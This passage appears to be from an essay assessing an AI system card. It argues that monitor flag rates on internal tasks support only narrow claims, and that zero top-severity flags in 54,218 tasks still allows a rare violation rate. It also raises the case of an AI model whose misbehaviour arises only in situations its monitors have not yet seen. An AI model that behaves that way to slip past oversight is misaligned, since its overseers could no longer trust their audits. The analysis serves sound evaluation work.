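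Neither method can support claims about a system's general character. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* criticises OpenAI's system card for drawing conclusions about alignment from flag rates on mundane tasks, and asks the company to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. The objection seems right. The comparison of flag rates supports the narrower claim that Astra receives fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI itself cautions that the comparison does not directly measure safety outside the company.

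An audit that finds no violations cannot rule out rare ones. The monitor gave Astra no flags at its highest severity level in the 54,218 tasks. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model would commit about 55 such violations in a million tasks. If the behaviour occurs only in a situation that has not yet arisen, a sample of past use contains no evidence about it.
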